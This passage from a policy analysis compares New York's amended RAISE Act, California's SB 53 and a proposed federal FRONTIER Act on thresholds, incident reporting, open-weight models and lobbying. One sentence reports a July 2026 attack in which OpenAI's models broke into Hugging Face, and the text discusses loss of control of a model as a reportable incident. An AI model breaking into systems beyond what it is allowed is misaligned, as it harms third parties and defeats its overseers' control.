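The new definitions in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) match California's on every point that decides who is covered. The thresholds are 10^26 operations for a frontier model and $500 million in annual revenue for a large frontier developer. Both states also count fine-tuning the same way, so a startup that lightly fine-tunes someone else's open model very probably has no duties in either state. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that companies are not frontier developers if they only host other developers' models or build applications on them.

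The later version drops the cost condition, the distillation clause, the duty to install safeguards and the deployment ban. The table shows how both versions apply to the earlier cases, assuming the distilled model is trained from scratch.

| Case | June 2025 text | Amended act |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2×10^26 operations for $90 million, by a company with $2 billion in revenue | Not a frontier model, no duties | Frontier model, full duties |
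| 2×10^26 operations for $278 million, by a company with no revenue | Frontier model, full duties | Frontier model, lighter duties |
| One $6 million distilled model, by a startup with no other models | Frontier model, but no duties | Not a frontier model |
| The same distilled model, by a company that has also trained a $278 million model | Frontier model, full duties | Not a frontier model |

At $2 per chip-hour, $6 million buys about 4×10^24 operations, a small fraction of the threshold. Dropping the distillation clause therefore frees large companies from separate duties for most of their small distilled models. The startup had no duties before, so the change does not affect it.

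The amended act covers the $90 million run and will keep covering such runs as computing gets cheaper. But it would not require a well-funded company with no revenue to publish a safety framework, even if the company does large training runs. Transformer noted that the June text would have applied to such developers, which are thought to include Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence.

New York also gave up its broader definition of an incident. The June text included cases in which a model acted without a user asking it to, if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. That would probably have covered the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The amended act uses California's definition, and a California official said the attack did not meet it.

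### The governor's memo on modified models

In her approval memo, Hochul addressed a concern of open-weight developers. She wrote that if a developer reports an incident involving a model that an unaffiliated third party has modified, the report "may describe limitations on the frontier developer's knowledge with respect to that incident" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). In *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, Berman and Oberfield (2025) took this to mean that developers could limit their liability by separating what they controlled from what others did.

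The statute does not include this provision. The amendment, as the New York State Senate published it, requires the reporting system to record the date of an incident, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more can file an amended report. The clause closest to this provision preserves a large frontier developer's right to argue that another person may be responsible for a harm, but it does not address gaps in the developer's knowledge or mention smaller developers.

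The omission probably matters little, because nothing in the act stops a developer from writing that it does not know what happened. It matters more whether the developer must report at all when someone else's modified copy causes harm. The memo leaves this open by referring to a report, "if any", and the act is as unclear as SB 53.

### Where New York still differs from California

California and New York require safety frameworks that cover the same topics, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls them identical. However, New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, so a company with a brief framework that satisfies California may have to expand it.

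New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The period begins when the developer determines, or has enough facts to reasonably believe, that an incident has occurred. The rule applies to all frontier developers, including those below the revenue threshold. For an open-weight developer, the looser starting point may matter more than the shorter deadline, because finding out whether a harmful copy came from its model often takes time.

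New York also requires large frontier developers to register by filing a disclosure statement with their addresses, contacts and main owners, and to renew it at least every two years. A privately held company must list everyone who holds a stake of 5 percent or more or has held one in the past five years. Registered companies share the cost of the state's oversight. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, neither earlier versions of the bill nor California's law included this charge.

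A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement on file. This is the only remaining clause that can make a release itself unlawful, and it depends on whether the developer has filed, not on how dangerous the model is. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid charges.

This penalty is for failing to file a statement that the section requires only from large frontier developers, not from someone running downloaded weights. The clause that sets the penalty is loosely worded, though, and refers to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines.

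The act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. DLA Piper (2025) notes that California's law has no specific language like this. A company selling access could try to keep its model out of New York by blocking customers there, but a company that publishes weights has no comparable option, because anyone who downloads them can run them in the state.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $2 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.15 percent of that revenue, while the June text's $30 million would have been 1.5 percent. As in California, these penalties apply only to large frontier developers. The amended penalty clause no longer mentions court orders.

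New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI, as well as Empire AI, a research computing consortium. SB 53 has no such exemption. The exemption has limited practical effect because few universities could pay for a run of 10^26 operations, and it does not cover independent nonprofits that publish open models. New York also lacks California's whistleblower protections. The earlier print of the bill included such protections and yearly independent audits, but the text that passed in June had neither.

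### Preparations for January 2027

The Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) office, in the state's Department of Financial Services, will run the system. Hochul announced its first full-time hire, the technology lawyer Marc Gilman, in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). She also said the state could look into safeguards such as an AI "kill switch".

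DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, and large frontier developers must register by January 1, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act and other AI safety laws, and said hiring was under way.

DIGIT can write rules to implement the act and can consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so it could explain when a developer must report an incident involving a modified copy of its model. The act gives it no express power to change the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, but it can recommend changes in the yearly reports it must publish from January 2028. Requiring a kill switch would probably take new legislation, because it would be hard to justify as a reporting or publication rule.

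Illinois has enacted a similar law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) identifies the law as SB 315, starting in 2027.

Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a much stricter successor, the "RAISE Act 2.0", at the end of October 2026. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), the bill would bring back a spending test, covering frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on developing their models over three years. This is partly meant to reach well-funded companies that have not yet released a product. State-licensed examiners would assess covered developers' safety practices, and DIGIT could limit the computing they use for training when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk.

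The bill would also let the attorney general ask a court to restrict a model's deployment in New York. Such an order could work at any time against a model that runs on its developer's servers, but it would have to come before release to work against an open-weight model.

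## How open-source advocates, AI companies and investors responded (2025 to 2026)

### Open-source advocates

In September 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the groups that had registered support for or opposition to SB 53. The list does not include Mozilla, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, the AI Alliance, the Linux Foundation or the Open Source Initiative, which had spoken for open-source developers in the debate over SB 1047. They may have found little to object to in a bill with no shutdown requirement and no duty of care over modified copies. But the last amendments came out only about a week before the final vote, and the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

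Some of these organizations were still following California legislation in June 2026, when Hugging Face and Mozilla joined GitHub, the code-hosting site, and the model developer Black Forest Labs in asking for changes to a different measure, the California AI Transparency Act. Its provisions on revoking licenses conflict with open-source licenses, which are meant to be permanent. SB 53 probably worried them less, but this is not evidence that they supported it.

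The AI Alliance (2025), whose members include Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, objected to New York's RAISE Act in a letter to legislative leaders on June 10, two days before the Senate vote. It called the bill a likely "de facto ban on the release of large open source models". It argued that developers would have to assess and reduce the risks of an indefinite range of later uses, although the people who deploy an open model control how it is used. The Alliance said this legal risk would lead developers to withhold models or bar New York companies from using them, and startups would have to pay for closed models or use outdated ones.

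The first step of this argument had some merit against the June text, which banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. But the text covered only a limited range of uses. The harm had to be mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage, and a developer was responsible for someone else's attack only if it was a probable consequence of the developer's own activities. The coalition dismissed the second limit as resting on "untested concepts", but foreseeability is an old idea in negligence law, though it is hard to predict how a court would apply it to published weights. The ban would also have affected few open models, at least at first. Llama 3.1 was well below the compute threshold, and Kimi K3 probably is too.

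Supporters also overstated their case. The advocacy group Encode replied to critics that the RAISE Act "does not include developer liability for misuse of derivative models". The June text had no separate clause on derivatives, but an attack using a modified copy could still count as critical harm if it met the bill's conditions. Encode's claim that the bill spared smaller developers who modify existing frontier models was better supported.

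The AI Alliance also called the compute threshold "a bad proxy for actual risk", because training keeps getting more efficient and smaller models already compete with the largest. Kimi K3's later performance supports this argument. But the argument is awkward for an open-source coalition, because one remedy would be to regulate smaller models, including the open-weight ones now below the threshold.

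The coalition's position had hardly changed since 2024, when it asked for a veto of SB 1047. From November 23, 2025, it ran advertisements against the RAISE Act that focused mainly on jobs. Field (2025), in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, put their cost at between $17,000 and $25,000 and their possible audience at more than two million people. Several universities are members, and none of those Field contacted said whether it had known about the campaign. Hugging Face's membership is therefore also weak evidence of its views.

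The enacted laws answer some of the worries that open-source groups had raised, and leave others open:

| Worry | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A state agency lowers the threshold | Agencies can only recommend changes | Legislatures can still lower it |
| A cheap distilled model brings its own duties | No distillation clause | A distilled model counts only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations |
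| The original developer answers for modified copies | No duty of care over copies and no ban on risky releases | Incident reporting is unclear, and ordinary negligence claims are still possible |

Neither law contains the duty that Mozilla wanted in 2024, to update the thresholds as AI proves safe.

### AI companies

Anthropic had said only that SB 1047's benefits "likely" outweighed its costs, but it fully endorsed SB 53. In its September 8, 2025 statement, Anthropic (2025) praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It also argued that without such a law, companies building increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety programs to compete. Anthropic already published the kind of documents the bill required, so the law would change little for Anthropic and would hold its rivals to the same practices.

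Anthropic called a threshold of 10^26 operations "an acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might not be covered. It wanted regulators to be able to update the rules as the technology changed. Open-weight developers would have reason to worry about this, because regulators could then lower the threshold.

In a letter to Newsom titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, OpenAI proposed that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025). The letter does not name SB 53. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code and was already working with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so the proposal would have relieved it of separate state duties. Lehane, the company's chief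 global affairs officer, also asked the state to exempt smaller developers from requirements that larger companies could more easily bear.

SB 53 gives OpenAI much less than this. The state's emergency office may recognize federal rules on incident reporting if they are at least as strict as California's. A European code doesn't qualify because it isn't a federal rule, and a company's own agreement with an agency probably doesn't either. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) repeated its 2024 warning from the SB 1047 debate that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety, but it was now also proposing terms for a state law.

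Meta and Google had openly opposed SB 1047. Neither company appears on the committee's lists for SB 53. Meta, Google and OpenAI did not respond when Zeff (2025) asked them about the RAISE Act for *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*. Meta's membership of the AI Alliance at least connects it to the campaign against the New York bill, but Google's view is harder to infer.

Anthropic had no official position on the RAISE Act when it passed in June 2025, but its co-founder Jack Clark criticized the bill on X. He wrote that the state could apparently impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor, technical violations, which he called "a real risk to smaller companies". He also objected to the broad definition of a safety incident, the 72-hour deadline for reporting one, and the lack of a clear chance to fix a deficient safety plan before the state acted.

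Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, replied that it applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on computing for the final training runs of frontier models. He added that courts typically reserve maximum fines for severe violations. He wrote that the 72-hour reporting deadline matched the rule for cyber incidents in financial services, and that a short first report would be enough.

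Bores was right about which companies the bill covered. It could apply to a company with few employees and no revenue, but only after the company had spent more than $100 million on training. The maximum fine for a first violation, $10 million, was less than a tenth of that. Clark's complaint about incidents was better founded, since a developer might have had only 72 hours to work out whether a removed safeguard was reportable. The March 2026 amendment dealt with the complaints about incidents and small firms, though it kept the 72-hour limit.

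Both companies supported the act after Hochul signed it on the condition that it be amended. Lehane called the combination of New York and California "a big step in the right direction", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, but repeated that OpenAI would prefer a single federal standard. OpenAI's support was consistent with its earlier complaints about states adopting different rules, because New York had agreed to adopt most of California's.

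### Investors and trade associations

Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, two of the most vocal opponents of SB 1047, are also absent from the committee's lists on SB 53. In New York, Andreessen Horowitz backed the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group. The group signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills, Transformer reported in October 2025. Bores said he had sent early drafts to the leading AI companies and received detailed comments from some of them. He said others gave no feedback and later spent money to defeat the bill, and he singled out California venture capital groups.

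The network's case rested on startups. American Innovators Network's *PROTECT NEW YORK’S TECH ECONOMY*, a campaign page written against the June text, told readers that "every startup will eventually be covered". It gave three reasons:

- the $100 million threshold added up a company's costs over its whole life, including all its research;
- more efficient training would let more organizations reach the threshold; and
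- the law also covered distilled models that cost only $5 million.

The first reason is partly right. Spending did accumulate over a company's life, but only spending on the final training runs of frontier models counted. A startup that never trained such a model could do research for decades without being covered by the bill.

The second claim is backwards, because as computing gets cheaper, more training runs fall below a fixed dollar threshold. The third leaves out the bill's separate test for a large developer, which excluded a startup with one cheap distilled model.

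Efficiency matters more under the laws as enacted, because neither has a cost condition. If computing became ten times cheaper, the $139 million run in the SB 1047 example would cost about $14 million, which many well-funded startups could afford. Startups that did such a run would be frontier developers, but those below the revenue threshold would have only the lighter duties and would not face the main civil penalties in either state.

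The revenue threshold therefore addresses most of the argument about startups. After Hochul signed the act, American Innovators Network's *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* thanked her for recognizing the needs of "Little Tech" in the amendments. The network still objected to a growing patchwork of state rules.

The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet had made the opposite criticism of SB 53, arguing that it should cover risky models whatever the size of the developer. No revenue threshold could satisfy both these trade associations and the investors, because a higher one would exempt more of the small developers that worried the associations, and a lower one would cover more of the investors' startups.

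The three associations also complained that a company could be fined $1 million for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They said they would drop their opposition if the legislature amended the bill. The Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it outright. In New York, the Chamber of Progress and another trade group, NetChoice, asked Hochul to veto the RAISE Act. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents the city's technology companies, welcomed the rewritten act as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy".

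The two laws now share most of their text, so the argument that they create a patchwork depends on the remaining differences, such as New York's shorter deadline, registration and fees. These add work for developers but do not impose conflicting requirements. A company that prepares its incident reports within New York's 72 hours will normally meet California's 15-day deadline as well.

The American Innovators Network also argued that the Constitution gives Congress the lead role in regulating interstate commerce. Courts have long read the Commerce Clause as limiting the states even where Congress has not acted. A state generally may not discriminate against businesses from other states, or burden interstate trade far out of proportion to the local benefit. Apart from New York's exemption for universities in the state, neither law obviously favors local developers, so a challenger would probably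 have to show that the burden on interstate trade far outweighs the local benefit.

MultiState, which tracks state legislation, wrote that New York's clause limiting the act to models with a connection to the state could help the law survive such a challenge. The clause offers less protection against a challenge over open weights, because their publisher cannot keep them out of New York. Open-weight developers therefore have a stronger burden argument than their closed competitors, but it is far from certain to succeed because the law mostly requires disclosure.

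### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores ran for Congress in a Manhattan district during the fight over his bill. In November 2025, a super PAC called Leading the Future chose him as its first target (Bellan, 2025, *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*). Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's backers include Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale.

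The committee argued that state laws would slow American progress and help China win the race for AI leadership, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. Bores answered that his act only put companies' voluntary safety commitments "into law". That describes the amended act fairly well, but the version passed in June went further because it could have stopped a company from releasing a model.

Leading the Future spent roughly $8 million against Bores, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Committees with ties to Anthropic spent $19.26 million supporting him, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. Bores lost the June 23, 2026, Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, with 35.0 percent of the vote to Lasher's 39.1 percent.

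It is hard to say how much the spending affected the result. Bores had more than twice as much AI-related spending behind him as against him. A committee backed by Michael Bloomberg also put $10 million into supporting Lasher, the retiring congressman's chosen successor. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) warned against treating the result as a simple victory for AI money. Fortune (2026) reached a similar view after 35 elections in which AI-related committees on both sides had spent more than $50 million for very little return.

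Newsday (2026) reported that Bores had warned the spending would deter other state lawmakers. His co-sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, later introduced the stricter RAISE Act 2.0 despite the spending.

### The federal contest

The RAISE Act's sponsors agreed with many of its critics that a federal standard would be better, but they did not expect Congress to pass one soon. Bores told Transformer that "the optimal version is one that exists".

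In December 2025, President Trump tried to stop the states without waiting for Congress by signing Executive Order 14365. The order could lead to suits against states in federal court, according to EDUCAUSE's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order as States Implement AI Laws*. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. A court could strike down SB 53 or the RAISE Act only if it found that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a valid federal law. The government could try to show such a conflict with the interstate commerce argument.

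In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) published a draft bill that would directly override the state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

On July 23, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill taken from the proposed Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Trahan is a cosponsor. The lawmakers' summary describes uniform national standards that would avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). That aim implies displacing at least some state requirements, because adding federal duties to SB 53 and the RAISE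 Act would only create another layer of rules.

The bill keeps the states' compute threshold. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) actually prints the figure as "10✖26", which read literally is 260 operations, but the drafters plainly meant 10^26. Its upper tiers combine revenue with spending on AI development, both measured over the previous three years:

| Tier | Gross revenue | AI development spending | Notable duties |
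|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework and yearly independent audit |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also assessment by a federally licensed verification organization |

A developer must meet both the revenue and spending figures to enter a tier. The company in the earlier examples, with $2 billion in annual revenue and a single $278 million training run, has full duties in both states. It would be a large developer under the federal bill only if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. A company with no revenue would stay out of both tiers however much it spent. The RAISE Act 2.0 would use a similar spending figure, partly to reach such companies.

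The bill deals with open weights more directly than either state law. Its definition of a "substantial modification" includes releasing a model's weights, if the release calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that first sold access to a model might therefore have to make new disclosures if it later published the weights. This makes sense, because the developer can no longer limit how people use or change the model once the weights are public.

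The licensed verifiers would judge whether a very large developer manages risk well enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test could help a company like Meta, which could not be sure under SB 1047 that a court would count the benefits of an open release. It would also require someone to put a value on those benefits and compare it with a small chance of mass casualties.

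The federal definition of a critical safety incident is broader than California's. It includes loss of control of a model and unauthorized modification of its weights, even if nobody is hurt. An ordinary open license permits modification, so fine-tuning a published model would usually not be an incident. It is less clear whether removing a model's safeguards would be an incident if the developer's license forbids it.

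The Commerce Department could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but could not lower them. This would protect open-weight developers from lower thresholds, the change they have most reason to fear. But it fits poorly with the bill's instructions to choose thresholds that cover dangerous models and to account for more efficient algorithms and chips. If efficiency gains made a model dangerous at 5×10^25 operations, the department could not bring it under the act.
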